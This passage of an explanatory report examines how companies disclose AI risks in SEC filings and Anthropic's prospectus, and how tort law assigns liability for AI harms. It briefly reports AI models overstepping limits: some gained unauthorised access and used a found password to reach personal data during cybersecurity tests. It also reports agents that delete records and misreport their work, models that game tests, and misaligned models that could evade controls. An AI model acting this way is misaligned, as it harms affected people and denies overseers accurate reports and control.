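The number has risen. In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues at Maastricht University (2025) used a program to search more than 30,000 annual filings from over 7,000 companies, covering the reporting years 2020 to 2024. It extracted about 50,700 different sentences containing terms such as "machine learning", "chatbot" or "deepfake". The researchers checked 385 of the matches by hand, and only two had nothing to do with AI. They did not measure how many relevant sentences the program missed, so the true figures may be slightly higher.

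| | 2020 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies that mention AI anywhere in the filing | 13% | 51% |
| Companies that mention AI under Risk Factors | 4% | 43% |
| Companies that mention AI in the description of their business | 12% | nearly 25% |
| Average number of AI sentences, in filings that have any | 5.0 | 9.3 |

Most of the growth in risk mentions came after 2022, with the share of companies rising about sevenfold by 2024. In 2024, 26% of companies mentioned AI as a risk without mentioning it as part of their business, and only 7% did the reverse. Companies that don't use AI can still face risks from other people's use of it. Baker Hughes, which makes equipment for the energy industry, warned that hackers were using AI to attack companies more often and more skilfully. That warning counts towards the 43%, though it has little to do with whether Baker Hughes's own AI is safe.

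Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues read the 2024 filings of 50 of the companies to find out what worried them. Ten were the largest listed US technology companies, 20 were a random sample, and 20 had mentioned AI only as a risk, for the first time that year. After the researchers dropped headings and empty remarks, 444 sentences remained. Two people independently labelled each sentence as legal, competitive, reputational or societal risk, or several of these. They agreed on between 82% and 95.5% of the sentences, depending on the category, and settled the rest by discussion.

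Companies wrote the most about legal risk, which covered new regulations, the cost of complying with them, lawsuits and intellectual property. Competition came next, mainly the fear of falling behind and the expense of keeping up. The ten technology giants averaged 17 sentences per filing on legal risk and eight on societal risk.

The researchers sorted the societal sentences with the taxonomy from the AI Risk Repository, the database that Migineishvili and colleagues compared with the state reports. It was developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and has seven broad domains. The filings covered some of them fairly well:

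- **Malicious actors and misuse**, especially cyberattacks and fraud, was one of the most common themes.
- **Privacy and security** was the other, usually in connection with the company's own use of AI.
- **Discrimination and toxicity** came up at about 30% of companies in both the random and the technology groups.
- **Misinformation** appeared more often among the technology giants, probably because some of them run social media.
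- **AI system safety, failures and limitations** appeared mainly as opacity, bias and unreliability, which companies outside technology disclosed more often than the giants did.

No company in the sample mentioned AI's damage to the environment or the job losses it might cause, which make up much of the domain of socioeconomic and environmental harms. None mentioned dangerous capabilities, the risks of many AI agents interacting, or the flooding of the internet with generated content. These gaps don't prove that all 7,000 companies ignored such subjects, because even a purely random sample of 50 would miss a topic raised by 2% of companies about a third of the time. But the sample included Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, which were building some of the most capable models and the data centres to run them.

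Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that the technology giants often attributed societal risks to third parties, such as suppliers of faulty data or customers who misuse a model, and rarely to their own decisions. Meta told investors that it might lack "insight into, or control over," what outsiders do with its technology. This is true and might well matter to a court, but an investor would learn little from it about what Meta does to make its models harder to misuse.

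Other companies were more specific. Blackstone Infrastructure Strategies, an investment fund, admitted that neither its manager nor the businesses it owns could "fully validate" how an AI system arrives at its output. Cognizant, which provides IT services, said that testing AI for security, accuracy and bias takes costly work that could "potentially impact our profit margins". Because the filing is written for shareholders, it treats this work as a risk, though an engineer would see it as what makes the product safe.

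Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues want the SEC to ask for more detail, particularly about what developers do to reduce the risks. They point to cybersecurity, where companies lengthened their disclosures after the SEC issued guidance, but acknowledge that researchers still disagree about whether those disclosures improved. Requiring more detail would probably make companies write less vaguely about risks they already recognise as their own. It would help the rejected applicants less, since a company can describe its material risks in great detail without mentioning people who cannot harm its business.

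### The count for the largest companies

A second count, from the business research group The Conference Board, looks much higher. Its *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* (2025) found that 72% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, described AI as a material risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. The 2025 count used annual filings available by 15 August.

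Most of the gap between 72% and 43% probably comes from differences in which companies were counted. Large companies have more lawyers, more uses for AI and more to lose in a shareholder lawsuit. The Maastricht team counted every filer, including investment funds, small banks and a company that runs Bitcoin cash machines, and the SEC let smaller companies leave the Risk Factors section out of their annual reports. The largest companies have little effect on the overall figure. If 360 of the 500 largest mentioned AI risks, about 41% of the other 6,500 or so would still have to do so to give 43% overall.

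The Maastricht figures for 2024 and the Conference Board's for 2025 rest largely on the same round of filings, because companies file their reports for 2024 in early 2025. The Conference Board also included some companies whose financial year ends in spring, because its cut-off was later. The two teams also counted different things. One searched for keywords, and the other reported companies that flagged AI as a material risk.

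The two sources also seem to differ on what worries companies most. In the Conference Board's count, 38% of companies cited reputational risk, more than any other kind, and 20% cited cybersecurity. In the Maastricht sample, reputation took up the fewest sentences of the four categories. Both can be right. A company that writes one sentence about its reputation and ten about the law still adds to the Conference Board's count for reputation, but the Maastricht averages are based on the number of sentences.

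In the Conference Board's breakdown of reputational risk, 45 companies feared that AI projects would disappoint, 42 feared mistakes in front of customers, and 24 feared mishandling private data. A chatbot that gives a customer dangerous advice would fall into the second group, as a risk to the company's brand. Only six companies raised unsettled legal questions, such as who is liable when an autonomous system causes harm, and after the PocketOS deletion that looks like an oversight.

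### AI washing

Companies can also mislead investors by exaggerating what their AI does or how much of it they use. This is called AI washing, after "greenwashing". Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC until January 2025, repeatedly warned companies against it.

That month the SEC brought a case against Presto Automation, a listed company that sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders. According to the SEC, Presto did not tell investors that the systems it first installed ran on another company's speech recognition. Presto later switched to its own technology and claimed to have eliminated the need for human order-taking, but people still had to step in on most orders. The company settled without admitting or denying the findings and agreed not to break the rules in future. The SEC did not fine it, citing its poor finances among other reasons.

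The false claims mattered to investors because a system that needs a person for most orders is expensive to expand. The case did not depend on whether any customer got the wrong order. Claims that deceive customers fall under consumer protection law instead.

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues suggest that fear of such cases may help explain why more companies describe AI as a risk than as part of their business. This is plausible because boasting about AI became riskier while warning about it remained low-risk. But Baker Hughes's sentence about hackers fits the same pattern and can be explained without fear of the SEC, and the study was not designed to separate that fear from other explanations.

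### Anthropic's prospectus

In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the leading AI developers of "gambling with our lives". Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reported that a colleague then put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. Semafor wondered how Anthropic's lawyers would describe that estimate in a risk factor for the company's planned public offering.

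Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October, gave 93 of its 335 pages to risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* (2026). SpaceX, the rocket and AI company that went public in June, used 38 of more than 250 pages. Anthropic's risk section has 69,800 words, against 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing, according to Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Length alone is weak evidence of candour or danger, since Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, wrote 50,400 words.

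The sentence that attracted the most attention begins, "Concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers". The concerns are that sufficiently advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people develop and run them without appropriate safeguards, particularly if someone misuses them, weaponizes them or lets them act with great autonomy. The main verb is passive, and its subject is "concerns". The sentence attributes the danger to advanced AI systems in general rather than to any particular company's, and it refers to Anthropic only as one of the places where people are worried.

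Other passages in the prospectus involve different actors. The table sorts some of those quoted in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026), *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (ABC News, 2026) and *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026).

| Danger | Who or what acts | Consequence named |
|---|---|---|
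| Existential catastrophe | "sufficiently advanced AI systems" | Risks to humanity |
| AI that acts on its own | "such systems" | Harmful actions at scale |
| An accident with any developer's AI | "a significant safety incident" | Damage to the industry's reputation, public backlash, regulation, harm to "our business" |
| Help with chemical or biological weapons | "our most capable models" | "meaningful assistance to malicious actors" |
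| Misaligned models doing Anthropic's own research | "our models" | Undermined safety work, models outside the intended controls |
| Too little computing power, or poor use of it | "we" | Uncompetitive models, poorly served customers |

In these examples, the actor is Anthropic when the risk is wasted computing power, its models when the risk is helping someone build a weapon, and AI in general when the risk is extinction. This may partly reflect the evidence, since Anthropic has tested its models for help with weapons and knows what they can do, whereas nobody has observed AI causing extinction. The legal danger of describing past events as hypothetical may also lead companies to be specific about what their models have done. Mills reports that Anthropic disclosed, as a past event, that four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity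 tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator and then opened somebody's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no sign of the models pursuing goals beyond their assigned tasks.

Anthropic mostly presents harm to others as a risk when it could hurt its own business. The clearest example is a passage about an accident, which tells investors that the company's business could suffer "even if our own models do not cause such harm", because the public and lawmakers might turn against the whole industry. The sentence does not mention the people hurt in the accident. Anthropic treats data centres similarly, noting the controversy over their use of land, water and power and warning that regulators may respond with new requirements or charges.

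Two exceptions are the sentence about existential risk, where the victim is humanity, and one Nolan quotes about AI concentrating wealth and power in ways that could "harm society". Both still appear in a section about what could hurt Anthropic's "reputation and brand, business, financial condition, and results of operations", as ABC News quotes it. Anthropic even lists the risk that insurers could not cover a catastrophe.

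Anthropic's risk factors section covers three of the topics missing from the Maastricht sample: dangerous capabilities, lost jobs and the environmental effects of data centres. The format of a risk factors section had always allowed these topics. By late 2026 they could plausibly cost an AI developer money, and Anthropic's lawyers included them.

### Does the prospectus play the danger down?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, criticizes Anthropic's SEC registration form in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). He complains that the filing mentions existential risk "briefly only in the passive voice" and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones. He thinks the company wants credit for a grand mission while sounding as much as possible like a normal business, and that it understates how much it would be willing to sacrifice for safety.

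Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the probability of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%, which gives this complaint some force. Someone who read only the sentence about "concerns" would learn that some people inside Anthropic were worried, but not how likely its chief executive thought that outcome was.

The usual reply is that a prospectus has a narrow legal purpose. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, traces the modern prospectus to the railway manias, after which companies had to warn investors of the risks they were taking. He thinks Anthropic did this with "unusual zeal". For this purpose, extinction is only one way to lose an investment. Suppose an investor would pay $100 for a share if there were no chance of extinction. If she puts the chance at 10%, she should pay no more than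 $90, the same discount she would want for a 10% chance that a competitor bankrupts Anthropic. That discount reflects only her own possible loss, not anyone else's.

Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings. The company raised $81.3 billion, a record according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and its shares closed 17% above the offer price on 19 November, their first day of trading. Disclosure law allows this because it is meant to let people take risks knowingly. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren had objected before the shares began trading, saying the risks needed more scrutiny before they became "intertwined with the public capital markets". DMNews adds that people who bought no shares face the same danger without having been asked.

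The narrow purpose explains why Anthropic keeps returning to its own business, but not why it uses the passive voice. If the aim is to warn investors, and managers believe the danger is real, a plain statement that *we* may build something catastrophic would do that better and would be harder to attack in a shareholder lawsuit. The State of AI, a website, makes the related point that talking about existential risk had long carried few consequences for Anthropic and had even been useful publicity, whereas managers are legally answerable for what they put in a prospectus.

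More likely, Anthropic's lawyers were worried about two kinds of plaintiff. The more the company discloses, the safer it is against lawsuits from shareholders. But if one of its models injures someone, an admission that managers foresaw the injury could damage the company's defense, because foreseeability is part of what makes a company liable. Chakravorti found that Anthropic itself warns, in a risk factor, that its public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation". A sentence that reports the concerns of people inside and outside the company without endorsing them is a reasonable compromise between the two risks, even if the lawyers did not write it with that in mind. Mowshowitz's criticism of the text can therefore be fair even if the lawyers did their job well.

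Chakravorti would prefer a second document, a "Public Risk Statement" about how Anthropic's products could harm everyone else. He argues that the company's legal form already supports this. As a public benefit corporation under Delaware law, it must report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct materially affects. So far, he says, its reports describe effort more than results. He also compared the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks he compiled with the charity Oxfam. Anthropic mentioned overreliance on AI once, in passing, and did not mention the loss of human skills.

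Some of Chakravorti's other examples are less convincing as gaps in this prospectus. Anthropic did not build the algorithm that wrongly flagged a person in the Netherlands for fraud, and the Kenyan worker who had to label disturbing content did that work for OpenAI, so Anthropic was not responsible for disclosing either case. A statement limited to harms from Anthropic's own products would be shorter and more useful, especially if it had to say, as he proposes, who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. But Anthropic's lawyers would presumably review that statement too, and each person it listed as harmed would have a better case against the company.

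## Liability: who pays after harm, and whether that makes AI safer

People who sue over harm from AI have to fit their complaint into one of a few kinds of legal claim, most of them much older than computers. The 140 shoppers still waiting for refunds have the easiest claim, because the retailer owes them money under the contract of sale no matter whether the clerk, the agent or the developer caused the delay.

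The woman with the heated slippers has no contract with the shop. Suppose the manufacturer recalls the slippers, the shop can't warn her because its agent deleted her address, and she burns her feet. She would have to rely on tort law, under which a court can order one party to compensate another for a wrong even if the two have never dealt with each other. In countries whose legal systems descend from England's, judges have built up most of this law case by case, and each US state has its own version.

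### Negligence

Negligence is carelessness that causes harm. To win, the woman must prove four things: duty, breach, causation and damage.

She first has to show that the retailer owed her a duty of care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that everyone has a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage property that their activities foreseeably put at risk. The retailer will reply that it only failed to warn her about somebody else's slippers. Courts are slower to find a duty to protect people from a danger that someone else created. OpenAI has used a similar defence in Florida, where a woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025. The company says it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI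 Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

Breach means falling short of reasonable care. If the retailer ignored its industry's safety standards, a court would treat that as strong evidence of carelessness. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that voluntary documents such as NIST's framework therefore already have some legal force. But following common practice is not a complete defence. In 1932 a US court held that a tugboat's owner had breached its duty by not fitting a working radio, although most tugs had none, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost without it. The retailer therefore can't escape liability just by showing that every shoe shop gives its refund agent a password that permits deletion. An ISO certificate would help it a little, but a judge could still ask why nobody checked the database for nine days.

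To prove causation, the woman must show that she would not have been burned without the breach. She must persuade the court that the shop would have written to her, that she would have read the letter and that she would have stopped wearing the slippers. The injury must also be of a foreseeable kind. A shop that loses its customers' addresses can foresee problems at its next recall, even if burnt feet are an unusual result of a refund backlog.

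Damage is the simplest part here, because she has burns, medical bills and perhaps lost wages.

She could also sue the developer for releasing a model that reports work it has not done. The developer might respond that the model passed its tests. That defence is getting weaker because Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. A developer that has read such findings knows that passing a test proves less than it used to, and a court may expect it to take that into account.

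### Defective products and strict liability

The woman's best claim is probably against the company that made the slippers. The EU and most US states apply some version of **strict liability** to makers of defective products, which means a maker can be liable without having been careless. A loose wire in one pair of slippers would be a manufacturing defect. If every pair overheats, the defect is in the design. If the slippers are safe except in bed and the leaflet leaves this out, the defect is in the warning.

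US courts have two main tests for a design defect. One is whether the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. The other is whether the maker could have prevented the harm with a safer design at a reasonable cost. The second test closely resembles negligence, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that product liability in practice combines strict liability with rules about care, in a mix that varies by state.

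A safer design for the refund agent is easy to find. It could require confirmation before deletions or automatically compare the agent's closing message with the database. The developer may also have failed to warn businesses that its model overstates what it has done. But the retailer wrote the agent's instructions and gave it the password, so the developer will argue that it supplied a sound component to a careless manufacturer.

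It is also unclear whether the agent is a product. In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues reviewed the few US decisions on software and found that courts usually did not treat it as a product unless it was part of a physical object. Defence lawyers don't find this very reassuring. In *USA Trends and Developments*, Ulmer, Phillips and Walton (2026) imagine a trial over a consumer app whose makers switched off its safety features because they reduced engagement. They most fear hearing the other side say, "They didn't have to design it this way." Ulmer and colleagues say that once jurors think in those terms, calling the app a service offers little protection.

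Another kind of strict liability covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a town. Van der Merwe and colleagues think developing the most capable models could conceivably qualify, especially if the models can carry out cyberattacks by themselves. But judges rarely add activities to this category, and they usually stop applying the rule once the dangerous thing has left its maker's hands. An AI agent that handles refunds is unlikely to qualify.

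### Where proof fails

Tran (2026) argues in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* that claims over AI systems are difficult because the systems are opaque and many organisations contribute to them. Opacity matters more for some claims than for others. The woman can prove that the retailer was careless without knowing why the model deleted good records, since her complaint is about the password and the nine days. She needs to know much more to show that the developer trained the model badly, and the developer has most of the evidence.

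When many parties contribute to an AI system, each can blame another for the harm it causes. Tran describes a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on a free model from the United States. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, the local company's liability is fairly clear, but the law has not settled whether the American developer owes the patient anything, or which country's courts would decide. Some victims don't know enough to identify a defendant. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that a person whose bank password was stolen with the help of AI may never learn that AI was involved.

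The law also excludes many losses that are easy to prove. Negligence law generally does not compensate **purely economic loss**, meaning money lost without an injury or damaged property. Judges worry that one mistake could otherwise lead to claims from an unlimited number of people. If the shoe shop stops taking returns for a week, the courier who normally collects them loses a week's work and will usually get nothing. A customer who spends an afternoon on the phone has lost too little to make suing worthwhile, even where the law allows it.

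Under one exception, a business may have to pay if it carelessly gives a customer wrong information and the customer loses money by reasonably relying on it. This exception decided the best-known case about a company's chatbot.

### Four cases

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and he asked Air Canada's website chatbot about discounted fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's actual policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded him C$812, including interest and fees.

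Air Canada had argued that it was not liable for information its agents or representatives gave, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which it called "a remarkable submission". It also saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. Other courts need not follow a small-claims tribunal, but they would probably agree, and the shoe retailer could expect the same answer if it blamed its refund agent. Moffatt needed only a screenshot and the price of the ticket, and did not have to explain how the chatbot worked or sue its developer.

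*Garcia v. Character Technologies* raised the question of whether a chatbot is a product. Megan Garcia sued in Florida in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to characters on the company's app. Her claims included strict product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices (Saunders-Medina, 2025, *Tort Liability and Governance for Artificial Intelligence*). In May 2025 the judge let most of the case continue. Tech Justice Law Project, an advocacy group that helped represent Garcia, reads the ruling as establishing that the model is a product and that its output is not protected speech.

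The ruling was more limited. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in the app itself, not the ideas expressed in it, and said only that she was not prepared *at that stage* to hold that the output was speech. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle. No jury heard the evidence and no appeal court reviewed the reasoning, so other judges are free to disagree.

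A San Francisco court is now considering the same question in *Raine v. OpenAI*. The parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI for wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence (*OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, Bloomberg Government, 2025). They say that OpenAI had technology for blocking requests for copyrighted material and chose not to use it on conversations about self-harm. This safer-design argument is fairly strong, because a company cannot easily call a safeguard impossible if it already uses it for something else. The family also relies on the consumer-expectation test (*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, 2026). OpenAI denies liability, arguing that the boy misused the product and that ChatGPT urged him many times to seek help.

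The court grouped *Raine* with other suits in February 2026. There were twelve at the time, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026), and 33 by 1 December, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI says that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside the stricter rules for products. If OpenAI won that point, the families could still sue for negligence, but they would have to show that the company was careless. In April, a judge refused to dismiss or pause a separate federal case about a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

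*Mobley v. Workday* resembles the invented case of the hiring tool that turned down 5,000 applicants. Derek Mobley says that employers using Workday's software rejected him for more than 100 jobs, and that the software discriminates by race, age and disability. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as the employers' "agent", meaning someone who acts on their behalf, because Mobley alleged that the employers had handed part of their hiring to Workday. In May 2025 she let people aged 40 and over join his age claim as a group. Mobley had met a "low bar", as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) put it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that courts look more closely at such a group after the two sides exchange evidence. Workday must also face claims under California law, according to Law360's *Workday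 Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to refuse the wider classes the plaintiffs want. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the company calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge". Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of these people. It adds that applicants report the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features as from nearly 500 that had not.

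We can learn very little from that comparison, because the statements come from people who are suing because they did not get jobs, and they would describe rejection whether or not the software made any difference. A proper test would compare how often older and younger applicants were rejected at each kind of employer, but Workday says the data it handed over does not include age. Lin will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, four years after Mobley first sued. If Workday wins, each applicant will have to sue individually.

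### Europe rewrites the rules and Washington relies on the old ones

EU lawmakers did not wait for a court to decide whether AI is a product. Their revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. (Free open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is exempt.)

The directive also helps claimants prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose evidence and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. It must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can rebut these presumptions, but it cannot avoid liability through its terms and conditions. A European family with a claim like the Raines' would not have to argue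 about whether a chatbot is a service.

Its list of harms is much narrower. People, but not companies, can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage and the loss of data that they don't use professionally. The list doesn't cover missing refunds or the deleted records, which were in a business database. It also leaves out discrimination, so the 5,000 rejected applicants would get nothing.

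A second proposal, the Commission's 2022 AI Liability Directive, might have helped rejected applicants. For claims based on fault, it would have eased access to evidence and created a presumption that a company's carelessness had caused the AI system's output. Kierans and colleagues quote its definition of the duty of care, which covered fundamental rights as well as life, health and property. The Commission abandoned the proposal in early 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. Applicants must now rely on national fault and discrimination law, and wait for the AI Act's postponed rules on hiring tools.

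The US administration has used existing liability law as an argument against new regulation. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing law would work better than new rules. President Trump has said that the Justice Department should step in if models get out of hand. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed a breach, the president's AI task force told developers to report incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm", but did not say what would happen to those that failed to do so.

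Legal experts told Eastland that current cybersecurity and product liability law may be too weak for the federal government to use in this way. A more basic difficulty is that most tort law is state law and depends on injured people to enforce it, so relying on existing law means waiting for families like the Raines, or for state officials, to sue.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, following Florida's suit in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main accusation is that the company called its products safe when they were not. Consumer protection law generally lets a state sue over a misleading claim without proving that it caused a particular person's injury, which avoids much of the difficulty with causation. But a company can comply by promising less. If OpenAI stopped telling parents that ChatGPT was safe,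 this part of the case would be harder to bring against future versions, even if the product hadn't changed. Some of the complaints go beyond misleading statements. Iowa, for instance, has a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents.

The European and American approaches therefore leave different people poorly protected. European claimants with a bodily injury get real help proving their claims, but those with other kinds of harm get almost none. American claimants can try many more legal theories, but each may have up to fifty versions across the states, and claimants don't know which will work.

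### Does the threat of paying make AI safer?

Bessent and Sacks want liability to prevent harm as well as compensate for it. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Companies compare the cost of a precaution with what they expect to pay if they leave it out.
2. Courts can trace harm to the company that should have prevented it.
3. The damages match the harm.
4. The company can pay them.

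If all four hold, a company will take every precaution that is worth its cost, and no regulator has to know which precautions those are. That is an advantage when the technology changes faster than the rules. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that an industry would find it harder to win over dozens of courts than a single agency, and that liability can push companies to do more than regulations require.

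The arithmetic comes from Learned Hand, the American judge who also decided the tugboat radio case. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge had broken loose and sunk while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand wrote that an owner is careless if the burden of a precaution, *B*, is less than the probability of the accident, *P*, multiplied by the loss, *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*

The shoe retailer's director did nearly the same sum, but counted only the retailer's own losses. The **Hand formula** counts everyone's.

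Suppose a developer could spend $50 million on a precaution that would remove a 1% chance of an accident costing $20 billion. The expected loss is 0.01 × $20 billion, or $200 million, so a careful developer would spend the money. The table shows what the developer would expect to pay if only one of the premises failed.

| Situation | Loss the developer counts | Probability it uses | Expected cost | Does it buy the precaution? |
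|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four premises hold | $20 billion | 1% | $200 million | Yes |
| Managers think the accident is ten times less likely than it is | $20 billion | 0.1% | $20 million | No |
| Victims can prove only a fifth of the harm | $4 billion | 1% | $40 million | No |
| The law does not compensate half of the harm | $10 billion | 1% | $100 million | Yes |
| The developer can pay only $2 billion | $2 billion | 1% | $20 million | No |

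A precaution this good is still worth paying for after one moderate failure of liability, but it may not be after two. If the law ignores half of the harm and victims can prove only half of the rest, the expected cost falls to exactly $50 million.

There are signs that companies respond to the expected cost of lawsuits. On the day the Raines sued OpenAI, the company published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve. Character Technologies stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots in late 2025, while it was fighting Garcia and other families in court. However, bad publicity and political pressure could explain both actions, and we can't observe what the companies would have done without the lawsuits.

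A company can only respond to the cost it expects, and its estimate may be wrong. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn of something like the "winner's curse" at an auction, where the bidder who most overestimates an object's value buys it. If five developers have equally dangerous models, the one that most underestimates the danger will release first and spend least on precautions. Liability does not correct that error until after an accident.

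Companies may also reduce their liability without reducing the danger. An internal memo about a risk can help an injured person in court, as can the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus, so a cautious lawyer might prefer that nobody investigate. One remedy is to make companies strictly liable for certain risks, since what they knew would then matter much less. Another is a legal duty to investigate.

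Courts could easily trace the harm in *Moffatt*, where one company made one false statement to one customer. Tracing it is much harder in a case like *Mobley*, where hundreds of employers use the software in different ways, and harder still when someone deliberately misuses a model. If a criminal uses a model to write a computer worm, the criminal is the obvious defendant but probably can't pay for the damage. To hold the developer liable, the worm's victims would have to show that the developer should have foreseen the misuse and guarded against it.

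American courts have disagreed about a similar question for years in suits against gun manufacturers after mass shootings. Kierans and colleagues prefer the rule for nuclear power, under which an operator that neglects security remains liable for what intruders do. Developers have warned so often that criminals could misuse their models that foreseeability is now easier to prove, and lawyers may act on this. Participants in a RAND panel summarised by Saunders-Medina thought lawsuits over stolen data might shift from the company that was hacked to the developer whose AI helped the hackers.

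Damages can be far too low for the harm done, or too high. Van der Merwe and colleagues give an example of the first problem: AI that interferes with an election damages a whole country without injuring anyone or breaking anything. Judges have also limited companies' liability for very large accidents because they thought the full amount would be unfair. Ulmer and colleagues worry about damages that are too high, especially "nuclear" verdicts, in which an angry jury awards enormous sums for emotional harm. Making a developer pay for every harm could also stop it from releasing a model that does more good than harm, because the developer does not collect all the benefits. Van der Merwe and colleagues think this danger is greater under strict liability than under negligence.

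The premise that **the company can pay** fails in the worst cases, and better evidence would not change that. Like the payroll-software company in the risk register, a developer cannot lose more than it owns. In the example, it would need to own at least $5 billion before the threat of a lawsuit justified the $50 million precaution. After its record share sale, Anthropic could probably pay for $20 billion of harm, but a start-up that runs a powerful free model could not. No developer could pay for an accident that killed millions of people. Lawmakers could require companies to carry insurance for more than they own, but only if insurers were willing to sell it.

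Liability works best on harms like a chatbot's false promise or a refund agent's deleted records, where the victims know what happened and the company can afford to pay them. It is weakest on the catastrophes that worry many AI researchers most. Van der Merwe and colleagues, who are generally sympathetic to tort law, would combine it with regulation, because breaking a safety rule is strong evidence of negligence and the threat of damages gives companies another reason to obey the rule. If they could have only one, they would choose regulation.

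### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil tries to make liability work even when a developer could not pay for the worst harm it might cause. A court cannot collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or leaves no court. Weil would therefore add punitive damages to the compensation for smaller accidents that came from the same danger, and set them according to the much larger harm the developer risked.

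For the developer that can pay $2 billion, suppose the flaw behind the 1% chance of catastrophe also creates a 10% chance of a small accident costing $5 million, and that only one of the two can happen. Under ordinary liability, the developer expects to pay $20 million for the catastrophe and $0.5 million for the small accident, so it skips the $50 million precaution.

The catastrophe would cost $18 billion more than the developer could pay. At a 1% chance, that is $180 million of expected harm that the developer will never pay for. To recover this through the small accident, which has a 10% chance, a court would have to award $180 million ÷ 0.1, or $1.8 billion, in punitive damages. The developer's expected cost then rises to $200.5 million, which equals the whole expected harm, and the precaution becomes well worth its price.

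American law makes such an award difficult. Most states reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a requirement that Weil would drop in these cases. The US Supreme Court is a bigger obstacle. It said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages more than nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. In the example, the punitive damages are 360 times the compensation. A court that stopped at nine times would award $45 million, which would bring the developer's total expected cost to only $25 million, and the developer would still skip the precaution.

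A jury would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and the award would be proportional to that estimate. If the true chance is 0.1%, the right award is $180 million, and if it is 0.01%, the right award is $18 million. Two honest experts could easily disagree tenfold. Regulators who set a maximum acceptable risk have the same problem, as Campos and colleagues admit about their own proposal, but they can set one figure for the whole industry and revise it later. Juries would produce a different figure in each case, and the developer would learn it only after the accident.

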